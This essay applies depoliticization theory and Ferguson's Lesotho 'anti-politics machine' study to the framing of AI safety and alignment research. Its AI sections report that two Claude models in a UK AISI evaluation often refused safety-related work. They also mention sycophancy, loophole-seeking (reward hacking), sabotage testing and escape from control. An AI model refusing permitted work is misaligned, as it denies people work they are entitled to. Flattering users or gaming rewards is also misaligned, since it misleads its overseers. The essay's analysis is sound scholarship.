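# Depoliticization theory and the framing of AI safety

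## What do political scientists mean by depoliticization?

Depoliticization means taking a contested choice out of open political argument. Governments do this when they hand the choice to an agency, bind it by a rule, or persuade people that no other choice is possible. The opposite, opening an issue to public choice and challenge, is called politicization, or repoliticization if the issue was open before. British political scientists developed the concept in the early 2000s, mainly to explain economic policy, and others have since applied it to energy, water and the rationing of cancer drugs. Whether it also fits AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, is a newer and less settled question.

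### The Bank of England in 1997

Until May 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set short-term interest rates after a monthly meeting with the Governor of the Bank of England. Labour won the general election on 1 May, and within a week the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, had given the decision to the Bank. The UK Debt Management Office's *Letter to the Governor on the new Monetary Policy Framework* (1997) reproduces his letter to the Governor, Eddie George. A Monetary Policy Committee made up of the Governor, two deputies, two other Bank officials and four outside experts would vote on rates every month. Brown cited Labour's manifesto promise to free the decision from "short-term political manipulation".

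The Chancellor gave up the monthly decision on interest rates, but the government kept the choice of inflation target and exchange-rate regime, and the Chancellor appoints the committee's four outside members. In June Brown set the target at 2.5% and told the House of Commons that a miss of one percentage point in either direction would trigger an open letter of explanation (Hansard, 1997). A Treasury observer may attend the committee and speak but has no vote, according to the Bank of England's summary of the 1998 Act that put the scheme into law. Under section 19 of that Act, in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), the Treasury may also give the Bank directions on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. Such an order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case.

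The Bank's directors discussed Brown's letter on 7 May. The Bank of England's *A Court of Directors at the Bank* (1997), the minutes of that meeting, records George's reply to newspapers that had called the Bank less than properly independent because it could not choose its own target. He thought the proposals were exactly right on this point, since setting the target was a political responsibility and carrying it out was the technical part. One director, Mrs Heaton, worried that short terms of office would make it easy for the new government to change who sat on the committee, and that the Bank would be less independent to that extent. George said that he had argued for four-year terms and Brown had first wanted two; they settled on three. He added that Brown saw the opportunity for change as part of the Bank's accountability.

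George's distinction between setting the target and implementing it is less clear than it sounds. When energy prices jump, inflation rises whatever the Bank does, and the committee has to decide how quickly to bring it back down, knowing that a faster correction means more lost output. Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026) summarizes evidence the Bank gave MPs in December 2026, in which it defended a patient approach because an immediate correction could cause "undesirable volatility in output". The Bank may well be right, but making that judgment means weighing jobs against prices, and economic expertise alone does not determine how much weight each should get.

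Politicians also still decide the framework itself. In September 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which oversees the Bank, opened an inquiry titled *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). The committee asked, among other things, whether monetary policy had become too independent of the government. It noted that inflation had averaged 2.5% since independence, compared with 7.3% in the thirty years before, though it had been above target for most of the last five years. The earlier average includes the 1970s, so the gap does not measure what independence achieved. The Bank replied that the core principles should stay and that the framework was ultimately for ministers and Parliament to determine.

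### "At one remove"

Most later work starts from a definition by Peter Burnham, a British political economist. Writing in 2001 about the Labour government, he described depoliticization as a way of governing by "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". Wamsley (2025) explains in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* that governments do this to protect themselves. Moving a decision somewhere less visible helps a government escape the consequences of unpopular policies, particularly those that impose market discipline. For example, a Chancellor who does not set interest rates can more easily avoid blame when mortgage payments rise.

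The definition does not imply that delegation is wrong, and there are serious arguments for handing some decisions to experts. A delegated decision is still political, but its political character is further removed from the minister. Burnham's explanation of why governments depoliticize is more open to dispute than the definition. He drew on Open Marxism, which holds that the state is part of capitalist social relations and has to contain the conflicts they produce. Wamsley objects that if everything a capitalist state does serves that end, the theory cannot distinguish depoliticization from the rest of government. The definition does not depend on Open Marxism, and most people who use it have dropped that part of the theory.

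In an article on the creation of arm's-length bodies, the political scientist Matt Wood adds a condition for successful depoliticization. Wood sees depoliticization "in action" where the new arrangement coincides with a decline in public opposition to the policies it recommends. By that standard, creating an agency is not enough evidence of depoliticization, because ministers who create one to deflect blame may still be blamed.

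### Principle, tactic and tool

By the mid-2000s "depoliticization" covered many things, and Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, complained that the literature had neither defined it clearly nor distinguished its varieties. They proposed three levels of analysis, from the most general to the most specific. The principle is a government's general view that politicians should stand back from some area, the tactic is the broad method by which they do so, and the tool is the particular body, rule or argument they use. In the case of the Bank of England, the principle was that elected politicians should not set interest rates, the tactic was to delegate, and the tool was the Monetary Policy Committee.

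They distinguished three tactics. In *institutional* depoliticization, a politician sets the broad terms and an appointed body is free to make day-to-day decisions within them. Besides the Bank, a British example is the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts that Chancellors once produced themselves. Wamsley reports that the reasoning behind such bodies is that self-interested politicians bend economic forecasts to suit elections.

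*Rule-based* depoliticization limits discretion by building explicit rules into decisions. Under Labour's "golden rule" after 1997, for example, the government would borrow only to invest over the economic cycle and would pay for current spending out of taxes. A minister facing a demand for money could point to the rule. But British governments impose such rules on themselves, and Wamsley notes how often politicians have broken or adjusted them. The rules may be as useful for making a government look disciplined as for actually constraining it.

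In *preference-shaping* depoliticization, politicians persuade the public that a matter is, or ought to be, beyond politicians' control. This requires no agency or rule. The usual British example is how Labour ministers of the same period talked about globalization. Conservatives in the 1980s had argued for free markets as a moral cause in a time of crisis. Their Labour successors, on the account that Wamsley takes from the political scientist Colin Hay, presented much of the same program as something that world financial markets made unavoidable. People can more easily oppose a program presented as a moral cause than one they have come to see as unavoidable.

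In practice, governments combine the tactics. Brown's reform created a committee, gave it an inflation target with a one-point margin, and came with a public argument that politicians could not resist manipulating interest rates before elections.

Flinders and Buller went on to call the word "depoliticization" a misnomer, because the politics continues in a different arena, a change they called "arena-shifting". The Bank fits this description closely, since the Chancellor gave up a monthly decision but kept the target, the appointments and the reserve power. The decision to delegate was also political, and Burnham later observed that politicians can retain some control over what they have ostensibly given away.

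A critic who calls a decision depoliticized therefore needs to show who can no longer challenge it, or who can do so only by a longer route. It is not enough to show that experts make the decision, because an expert decision can still be political. Pointing out that ministers hold reserve powers does not refute the criticism either, since they usually keep such powers when a decision is depoliticized. Wamsley cites a recent formulation along these lines, in which depoliticization is an attempt to limit particular kinds of democratic intrusion that those in power find threatening.

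### Hay's ladder and the three forms

The work described so far focuses on ministers. Hay's *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) defines politics more broadly, as "the realm of contingency and deliberation", which exists wherever people could act otherwise and can discuss what to do. Hay in effect ranks issues on four levels. The lowest is the realm of necessity, which contains things that people take to be fate or nature. Above it are the private sphere, where individuals, families and firms choose for themselves, then the public sphere of open debate, and finally the governmental sphere, where the state deliberates and decides. Depoliticizing an issue means moving it down these levels, and politicizing it means moving it up.

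Some of Hay's examples appear in *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, a critical chapter on his model. When people began to question the authority of the Church, matters that had seemed settled by God became matters of human choice, and so left the realm of necessity. The smacking of children went from an issue for the home to one for the legislature. Issues also move down the ladder, as when the British government sold state assets in the 1980s, or when environmental damage becomes a private matter because the proposed remedy is for shoppers to choose greener products. The chapter argues that the ladder describes these movements without explaining them. Hay traces them to what voters, journalists and politicians believe, which in the critic's view leaves out the ideology and economic system that gave them those beliefs. This is a weakness if one wants a theory of causes, but the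 ladder still describes where an issue stands now and where it stood before.

Wood and Matthew Flinders turned the downward steps into three forms of depoliticization. In *governmental* depoliticization, the familiar form, ministers delegate decisions away from the central state to technocrats and arm's-length bodies. In *societal* depoliticization, an issue drops out of public debate because the press, interest groups, politicians and celebrities talk about it less. In *discursive* depoliticization, people present an issue as fate. Wood gives the example of climate change in *Rethinking Depoliticisation*. People may discuss it a great deal, but if they never suggest that anyone could do something about it, the issue is depoliticized in the discursive sense. He also cites immigration, which can dominate the news while politicians discuss only the option of limiting it as far as possible.

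An issue may therefore be depoliticized in one sense and highly salient in another. Wood's examples are IVF treatment and prostitution, where the state may keep its distance while society argues loudly about what ought to happen. With interest rates, delegation and public quiet went together for the first decade, as one would expect from Burnham's account. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean, who later joined the Bank, estimated that inflation would be far enough from target to require an open letter perhaps 40% to 60% of the time, but the first letter took ten years to arrive. Then inflation rose, and by 2026 societal depoliticization had broken down, with MPs asking whether the arrangement still suited the country. Governmental depoliticization continued because the committee still took the decisions, and the Bank of England's *Bank rate increased to 4%* (2026) records the increase it made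 that November.

Burnham thought that work using wider schemes like this one had made the concept all-encompassing. If delegation, silence and fatalism all count as depoliticization, nearly any policy will be depoliticized in some respect. Writers can avoid this problem by saying which form they mean each time they use the term.

### Technocracy and post-politics

The idea of technocracy, rule by people whose claim to decide rests on expertise and not on election, is older than both the scheme and the ladder. In the early nineteenth century, the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon wanted scientists and industrialists to direct society, and American engineers gave the idea its modern name after the First World War. Sociologists revived it in the prosperous years after the Second World War to describe what democracies were becoming. *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* quotes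 the Swede Ulf Himmelstrand, who in 1962 saw ideological battle giving way to "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none" and called this depoliticization. His phrase suggests asking whether people really do agree on the goals, because if they do, a technical discussion of means is harmless enough. In the 1970s, economists added the argument for technocracy that politicians seeking re-election would stimulate the economy before every vote and so could not make credible promises about inflation. Technocracy is a condition defined by who rules, whereas depoliticization is something that people, often elected politicians, do to an issue.

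The post-political thesis is a philosophical critique of consensus itself. The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe, in *On the Political* (2005), separates "politics", the ordinary business of parties and institutions, from "the political", the conflict between groups that she considers part of any human society. She borrowed the idea from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the political by the distinction between friend and enemy, but she wanted democracy to turn enemies into adversaries who fight by shared rules. She thinks that when the main parties converge on the center and treat the remaining questions as management, the conflict resurfaces as moral condemnation or right-wing populism. The French philosopher Jacques Rancière, in *Disagreement* (1995), uses "police" to mean the whole order that assigns people their places and decides whose speech counts. Politics in his sense is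 rare and happens only when people who have no recognized part in that order act as the equals of those who do. Rancière considers a consensus among recognized stakeholders, with experts settling the details, to be the disappearance of politics, however many people the organizers consult.

This sense of the political is much broader than the one Burnham, Flinders and Buller use. They ask where a decision is made and how far that is from an elected minister. Mouffe and Rancière ask whether anyone can contest the order within which the decision makes sense. (Wood (2022), in *Rethinking depoliticisation*, invokes Schmitt in calling for governance scholars to look beyond the state, while admitting that the result is very different from Schmitt's.) If Parliament repealed the 1998 Act and the Chancellor set interest rates again, the governance scholars would see a clear case of politicization.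 Little would have changed by Mouffe's test, so long as every party with a chance of office wanted the same low inflation and took the same view of financial markets. Equally, if there were a fierce conflict over what an expert agency is for, she would have no reason to call that post-political. Her test can identify things that a list of agencies and powers would miss, but it is much harder to show that a debate is not post-political, since a critic can nearly always name some assumption that the parties share.

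### AI safety, alignment and the charge

AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially the most capable ones. Companies train these systems with software that adjusts billions of numerical settings until the output fits a vast body of text and other data. Further training rewards the behavior the developers want. Nobody writes the resulting behavior line by line or can confidently determine it by inspecting the settings, so researchers test systems for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks. They also build safeguards against misuse and watch for behavior the developers did not intend. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control altogether, with catastrophic results. Others in the field work on policy questions, such as what companies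 must disclose, who should test a system before its release, and when a government should step in.

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals and values they are supposed to. A system that flatters its users because flattery earned high ratings in training is a small example of misalignment. This definition of alignment leaves open who decides what the goals and values should be. It might be the company, the person using the system, a government or the public, and they will not always want the same thing.

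The charge of depoliticization begins from that gap. Critics argue that AI safety and alignment present choices about power, purpose and acceptable risk as technical problems. Power here means who may build and direct the most capable systems, and purpose means what the systems are for, including whether some should exist. An engineer can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but measurement cannot settle how many failures a society should accept, or whether the people exposed to the danger are the ones who stand to gain. In George's terms, these questions concern the target, not its implementation. An elected Chancellor set Britain's inflation target in 1997, announced it in Parliament and had to defend it there. Critics of AI safety doubt that anyone comparable has set the target for AI.

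Burnham, Flinders, Buller and Hay were writing between 2001 and 2007 about matters other than AI, so applying their concepts to AI safety is an inference. One difficulty is that Brown had a decision to give away, whereas most of the important decisions about AI were never in a minister's hands, because private companies chose what to build and when to release it. On Hay's ladder, such choices began on the private rung, and a government that starts to test or regulate models moves those choices up, even if it discusses them in dry technical language. The anthropologist James Ferguson studied an "anti-politics machine", an aid project in Lesotho whose planners described poverty as a technical matter while the state's bureaucracy grew. His study may therefore be a closer parallel than the Bank, because it focuses on how experts describe a problem.

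## How did an aid project in Lesotho become the "anti-politics machine"?

Lesotho is a small, mountainous country surrounded by South Africa. From 1975 to 1984, foreign donors paid for a project to develop farming in Thaba-Tseka, one of the country's remote mountain areas. The project failed by its own measures. Ferguson arrived in 1982 and studied the planners and officials as well as the villagers. In *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), he argued that the project had important political effects even as it failed.

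### What the donors planned

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), a reader's review of the book, lists four funders: the Canadian International Development Agency (CIDA), the World Bank, Britain's Overseas Development Ministry and the government of Lesotho. According to Ludewig's *Reading Notes*, only 5% of the land was arable and 90% was suitable only for grazing, so livestock was the priority. The planners wanted to divide the range into eight blocks of 4,000 hectares, control the grazing on each and introduce better breeds. Crop farmers would get improved seed, other supplies and expert advice. The first phase also included a road and a regional center. In the second phase the planners widened the scheme into "integrated rural development" and tried to decentralize government, so that district officials would coordinate services that ministries had run from the capital, Maseru.

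Little of this worked. In August 1979 project staff set up a grazing association on 1,500 hectares of fenced land, and CIDA's evaluators called it "an outstanding achievement". Ferguson records, in an extract in Thought Provokers' *Practicing "Development" (Ferguson, 1990)*, that by the end of 1980 people had cut or knocked down much of the fence, stolen the gates and burned down the manager's office. The planners had assumed they could regulate the range as they pleased, but Lesotho's laws did not give them that power. Ludewig adds that only owners of high-quality animals could join the association.

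The decentralization scheme collapsed in 1980–81, and CIDA had left by March 1984. In his concluding chapter, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State* (Sharma and Gupta 2006), Ferguson reports that officials in Ottawa told him they had ended the project on its merits, not for lack of money. CIDA's evaluators had already found in 1979 that local people thought village life had worsened since the project began.

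### A country of farmers, on paper

Ferguson traced the failure to the way the agencies described Lesotho. In a 1975 report, World Bank economists called it a "traditional subsistence peasant society" that modern economic development had barely touched before independence. They correctly reported that most rural households grew crops and earned little from them, and that more than 60% of the young men in the area worked in South African mines. But they concluded that poor soil and failed harvests had recently driven farmers abroad to look for work.

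Men from Lesotho had been going to work in South Africa's mines for more than a century. Even in the best years, a typical household in Thaba-Tseka grew less than half of what it ate and depended on miners' wages for much of the rest. When villagers complained about their economic situation, they talked about labor practices and immigration laws that let the mining companies exploit them, and seldom mentioned farming. The economists knew about the migration, but they treated it as a symptom of bad farming and left out its place in the South African economy.

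This mistake was convenient for aid agencies. The World Bank and CIDA could supply seed, roads and breeding stock, but they could not set wages in South African mines or change apartheid South Africa's immigration laws. An analysis that traced Lesotho's poverty to those causes would have left them with no project to fund. In Thought Provokers' *Constructing “Development” (Ferguson, 1990)*, a set of extracts from the book, Ferguson explains that nobody needed to censor such analyses, because agency staff would have dismissed them as useless, and for an agency's purposes they would have been right. He noticed that the statistics were "always wrong in the same way", which careless research alone would not explain.

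Ignorance does not fully explain this either. The World Bank had engaged a sociologist to help appraise an earlier Lesotho project, according to its *Rural development credit to Lesotho includes sociologists*. Development writers also knew that Lesotho's government was unpopular and unelected, but could not say so in a World Bank report.

### Cattle as retirement savings

Families in Thaba-Tseka kept large herds on poor pasture and seldom sold an animal, even when they were short of money. The economists assumed the cattle were too low in quality to sell or the owners could not reach a market. Project managers also blamed traditional values, which they thought kept people from treating cattle as a business. So they proposed better breeds, a local market, smaller herds and fenced pasture.

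The cattle owners Ferguson asked knew where the market was, how to get there and what prices were almost from day to day. They kept their animals as savings because a miner's working life was dangerous and often ended in injury. If a miner sent cash home, his wife, relatives and neighbors could all claim some of it, and it was soon spent on urgent needs. Under the local rules, a man could freely turn cash into cattle but was supposed to sell cattle only in serious need. Ferguson called this arrangement the "bovine mystique". Cattle also gave an absent man a place in village life, and families used them to pay bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. Not all villagers approved of the system.

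Selling in a drought made little sense, because everyone would be selling at once and prices would collapse. An owner could do better by keeping the herd and hoping that enough of it survived. Owners also objected to improved breeds, telling officials that the new animals would die in the mountains and would need fodder, which owners could grow only in place of badly needed food. Officials almost always recorded these objections as a lack of understanding.

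Astral Codex Ten's reviewer imagines economists studying an American suburb by the same method. They might mistake the vegetable gardens for subsistence farming and conclude that people keep their retirement accounts because they cannot find buyers for them.

### What the failed project did

The ruling Basotho National Party had lost the 1970 election and refused to give up power, and the mountains were an opposition stronghold. The party's Village Development Committees served as its local branches. Project managers recruited hundreds of laborers through these committees, and villagers often alleged that party supporters got the jobs. When Ferguson asked the project coordinator about this in 1983, the coordinator said he had never heard of any link between the committees and the party, and that the government had told the project to hire through them. "We can't afford to get involved with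 politics," he added. By trying to stay out of politics, he had left the hiring to one side of a political conflict.

The project also needed land for growing firewood and breeding ponies. The government took good fields without compensation from villagers, who were often its political opponents. A local student wrote that the project promised jobs to those who lost fields, employed them for two months and then dismissed them as unfit. Villagers uprooted the saplings and unknown people drove the ponies off cliffs, while officials wondered why anyone would oppose growing trees and breeding ponies.

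Meanwhile, Thaba-Tseka became the capital of a new district and gained a post office, a police station, an immigration office, a prison, health workers and agricultural services. Near the end of the project, the government stationed many troops there, and the new road made the area easier for them to reach. Ferguson claims only that the project was unintentionally instrumental in the militarization, not that it caused it.

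### Effects without a conspiracy

Ferguson calls such results *instrument-effects*, meaning regular effects of a project that work as instruments of power even if nobody planned them. He took the idea from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who had asked what purposes the prison's continual failure to reform criminals might serve. Ferguson found that the project in Lesotho extended the bureaucracy while making both poverty and the state look like technical matters. The book's title plays on the "anti-gravity machine" of science fiction, with politics suspended instead of gravity.

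Ferguson insists that "this is not any kind of conspiracy", and one isn't needed to explain the events in Thaba-Tseka. Planners wanted a project they could carry out, and donors worked through the government because it was the government. Officials blamed resistance on ignorance because their own authority rested on education. Ferguson says plainly that the government had a political aim, control over the mountains, but the planners did not share it, and the government did not design the whole project to achieve it.

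As the bureaucracy grew, more people had to "stand in line and await rubber stamps", but Lesotho's rulers did not become much better at getting what they wanted. The state's expansion is also what most distinguishes this case from that of the Bank of England, where a Chancellor publicly handed over a decision. In Thaba-Tseka, the state took on more functions while the donors described its work as neutral services.

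### Rendering technical

The anthropologist Tania Li later called the first step in this process "rendering technical." In *The Will to Improve* (2007), a study of development programs on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, she describes how experts draw a boundary around a problem and identify the parts they know how to treat. This leaves out questions about who owns the land or who profits from cheap labor. In Lesotho, experts treated poverty as a matter of low yields and poor livestock, and left the mines out of their explanation.

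Li's term is narrower than Ferguson's, because experts can render a problem technical without extending anyone's power. It is also easier to try out on alignment research. Li treats rendering technical as an attempt that can fail. Some of the farmers she studied occupied land inside a national park, which reopened the question of ownership that conservation experts had left out.

### Was it really a machine?

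Critics have called Ferguson's argument functionalist, meaning that it explains a thing by the use it turns out to have. He invites the charge when he suggests that failed projects may keep attracting support because they have political uses. A useful effect cannot explain why donors fund the next project unless somebody notices the effect and acts on it. Ferguson himself makes this criticism of writers who held that African states expanded because their ruling groups needed them to. His own suggestion is more cautious, but he also doesn't show that anyone notices the effect and acts on it.

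He gave a better explanation in a 2013 interview with Gilman and Ticktin, *Humanity interview with James Ferguson, pt. 1*. Development experts, he said, were good at producing "usable objects", descriptions of problems to which an agency could attach a program. These descriptions helped them argue for more money and explain why the next project would go better. On this account, agencies follow failed projects with new ones because their staff need them, whether or not the projects also serve the state.

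Another objection is that the word "machine" leaves too little room for the people who run a project. The anthropologist David Mosse, who worked for years on a British-funded farming project in India, wrote in *Cultivating Development* (2005) about the consultants and field staff who interpret donors, officials and villagers to one another and work hard to make a project look coherent. The University of Manchester's *Two contrasting anthropological approaches to development* similarly contrasts Ferguson's interest in side effects with Maia Green's interest in why practitioners act as they do. This is a fair criticism of the theory, though Ferguson's book does describe a good deal of individual behavior. It also describes plenty of resistance, which is a harder problem for him. People cut fences and burned down an office, so politics disappeared much more completely from the donors' documents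 than from the villages.

Venugopal (2022), in *Rendering Politics Legible in Development*, argues instead that planners count whatever is known as technical and use "politics" as a label for the unknown things that might disrupt the project. The coordinator who knew nothing about the village committees fits this description well. The account also implies, discouragingly for reformers, that hiring experts to study local politics does not make development more political, because what they learn becomes one more technical input.

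Ferguson also acknowledged that it is hard to generalize from one project in a country as unusual as Lesotho. He thought some generalization was possible because the same experts and standard remedies appeared everywhere. In Zimbabwe in 1981, he found officials awaiting a consultant who knew almost nothing about the country but, they assured him, "knows development". He also pointed to South Africa's "betterment" schemes, which reorganized villages and pastures in the name of better farming and became a means of controlling displaced people. These schemes show that technical language can accompany coercion elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence of unintended effects, since the apartheid government wanted that control. Ferguson said such parallels would not prove that the pattern was inevitable or universal.

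Ferguson has since become more explicit about these limits. In the 2013 interview he contrasted a "swarming" state power, with more offices and more procedures, with a state that can control people. In the second part, published by Humanity, he warned against turning his critique into simple hostility to the state, and said the real question was how people want to be governed. He told Loher, Piart and colleagues (2016), in *On the New Politics of Distribution*, that the anti-political effects he had seen in Lesotho were an empirical finding and could not be deduced from theory. He noted that public services in South Africa had raised people's expectations and led to constant protests. Consulting people does not rule out an anti-politics machine either. He reminded Curtis (2012), in *Interview with James Ferguson and Akhil Gupta*, that "popular participation" had been one of the big new ideas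 at Thaba-Tseka.

### What counts as an anti-politics machine

Ferguson gave no checklist, but his argument implies six conditions:

1. Experts or officials describe a contested problem so that its causes are ones they can treat, and they leave out important causes that involve power or conflicting interests.
2. An organization with money and staff acts on that description. A misleading report that nobody uses is not enough.
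3. The intervention has important effects that its stated aims do not explain. At Thaba-Tseka it also failed to achieve those aims, and a project that largely achieved them would be a weaker case.
4. Bureaucratic state power expands, so that people have to take more of their affairs through official channels, even if the government gets no better at carrying out its plans.
5. The technical description makes both the original problem and the growth of state power harder to challenge politically. Evidence of this has to come from what people can and do contest, as well as from official documents.
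6. These effects form a regular pattern that does not depend on a hidden plan. Some participants may want the political results, but the explanation must also work for those who sincerely want to solve the stated problem.

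## Does alignment research describe its problem the way aid agencies described Lesotho?

Alignment research describes its problem somewhat as aid agencies described Lesotho. World Bank economists attributed poverty there to bad farming, a problem the Bank knew how to treat. Alignment researchers study AI models that behave differently from what somebody intended, a problem they can measure and sometimes correct. Both groups largely leave aside ownership and conflicting interests. But the economists were wrong about Lesotho, whereas AI models do misbehave, so the rest of Ferguson's argument is harder to apply to alignment research. Critics of AI safety have mostly made their case without drawing on Ferguson, so applying his six conditions to their evidence is an inference.

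### Models that depart from intentions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by its researchers Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes how they check whether AI systems "reliably follow intended goals". They tested four models as coding assistants at an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage attempts, though two versions of Anthropic's Claude often refused to take part in safety-related work. The test is sensible, but the researchers take the company's goals as given, so they can find out whether a model is failing its developer but not whether the developer is asking for the right thing.

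This way of defining the problem goes back at least to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the 2016 paper turned the worries of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI, into a technical agenda with five problems. A system may do damage while pursuing its goal, or find a loophole that earns a high score without doing the task. People may be unable to check work that is too long or too difficult for them. A system may cause harm while trying out new actions, and it may fail in conditions unlike those it met in training. All five problems arise in the system or its training, where engineers can address them, so Li's phrase "rendering technical" describes this agenda well.

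More recent agendas are broader. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international list of research priorities, covers risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control, and "societal resilience", which includes monitoring AI's wider effects and responding to incidents. It has a separate section on defining a system's purpose, but that section is about one page long, compared with seven pages on designing and building the system. Page counts are crude evidence, but these proportions are what one would expect from people whose skills lie in design.

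*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) contains the most detailed criticism of such definitions. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, was responding to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just published. The report's glossary defined safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". It defined a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the people who use the system and the rules they work under.

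Dobbe thinks the experts confused safety with reliability. An engineer can judge the reliability of a single part, but safety depends on how all the parts work together, including the people. Facial recognition that works perfectly can help someone with bad intentions marginalize a group of people. Conversely, airlines can safely use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because pilots get live measurements and know how to respond to a surprise. Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in dependable systems, similarly complain that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the opposite of what is needed.

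Dobbe wants AI policy to learn from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies organizations and human error along with machines. This would not necessarily bring politics back in, because system safety is also an expert discipline, and its specialists could end up deciding which social factors count. Venugopal's point about aid applies here, since what experts learn about politics can become one more technical input. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of lessons from technological disasters, makes a related point when it warns that "culture is not an operating system". Managers cannot simply install a safety culture, because existing norms and hierarchies affect which safety measures their staff can take.

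### Whose intentions?

In 2023 the British government worried that advanced AI systems might no longer be aligned with "our values and intentions". In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger asked which of the government's technical experts had the training to say whose values and intentions those were. They also asked who decides which risks are low, and for whom those risks are low.

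Dobbe found a similar gap in the International AI Safety Report. The report discusses harm that occurs even when users intend none, but does not make clear whose intentions matter. A user may be unable to foresee that a model will malfunction in a particular setting. Once the developer knows that it does, the harm is foreseeable, and calling it unintended can shift responsibility onto the user, who is least able to prevent it.

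An alignment researcher might reply that finding out what people want is part of the technical problem. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) answer this by distinguishing *normative uncertainty*, where a system does not know something it must learn to act well, from *normative indeterminacy*, where people have no prior standard or consensus for it to learn. Suppose a hospital uses AI to help allocate a scarce treatment. The system can ask a patient which of two drugs they prefer. But if doctors, patients and taxpayers disagree about who should have priority, there is no existing answer to find, and somebody has to decide. Dobbe and his colleagues conclude that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety as well as a means of achieving it.

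### Did the experts leave out the causes that matter?

The International AI Safety Report lists labor market disruption and market concentration among the risks, and notes that competition leads companies to give risk management a lower priority. But it concentrates on technical remedies. Similarly, World Bank economists reported the migration from Lesotho to the mines and then planned a livestock project.

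Leaving something out is not always a mistake. An engineer writing about corrosion in a bridge does not need to discuss the tolls. The aid agencies' omission in Lesotho mattered because miners' wages explained much more about rural poverty than grazing did. To make the same charge against alignment researchers, a critic has to show that ownership, labor conditions or market pressure cause a large part of the harm the researchers are trying to prevent.

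There is some reason to think that market pressure does. In a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the safety researcher David Krueger said he expected trade-offs between safety and performance to persist. He dislikes the common term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can give up a fixed amount of performance and then have an aligned system. If Krueger is right, better techniques can make the trade-off easier, but every developer will still have to keep choosing how much performance to give up, and a company with impatient investors and close competitors will tend to give up less.

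In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (March 2025), the safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that technical alignment is enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems do not cause a catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which is already "aligned" in the sense that power stations produce electricity and bombs destroy cities when their operators want them to. The remaining danger of nuclear war is institutional. The comparison shows that alignment may not be sufficient, but it is less useful for judging whether alignment is necessary, because nuclear weapons have no goals of their own.

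### Who is equipped to do the work

Describing a problem as technical also suggests hiring technical experts to solve it. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, which said in its first progress report that it was "hiring technical AI experts into government at start-up speed". That year, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson objected to this trend in *Science*. Their article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued for a sociotechnical approach, which treats technology and its social setting together. They also noted that the large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

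Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, studied how members of the field develop and maintain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analyzed four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They traced these ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Members then take the ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations.

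In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024), Shazeda Ahmed explained the reason for the study. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting a lot of money into the field, and she wanted to see how this would affect a small, close-knit community. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to do research instead of teaching, and she thought they had accepted it without looking into the ideas behind it. Bankman-Fried's company soon collapsed, but the community kept growing. Ahmed also complained that people on its forums sometimes advised each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

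*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and uses it to warn of a "monoculture", in which people who trust each other stop checking each other's claims. The four sites are a reasonable place to look for shared assumptions, but they cannot show how common those assumptions are. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth, including the AI ethics researchers who often oppose the safety field, so the study does not establish that safety researchers are more insular than their critics.

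There is also evidence that safety researchers disagree more than outsiders suppose. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with 17 safety experts, found more opposition than expected to the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Seventeen people are too few to measure opinion in the field, but enough to show that it has no single doctrine. Still, researchers who disagree about what will go wrong may agree that technical people should deal with it.

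### More of the same work

Alignment research has money and staff. In February 2026 UK AISI announced grants for 60 alignment projects, in a program whose total funding had reached £27 million, and the large AI companies employ alignment teams. Ferguson's idea of "usable objects" helps explain why these organizations favor a technical description. A safety team at an AI company can change how the company trains a model, but it cannot change who owns the company or how fast a competitor moves. An analysis that traces a problem to the training data therefore gives the team something it can act on.

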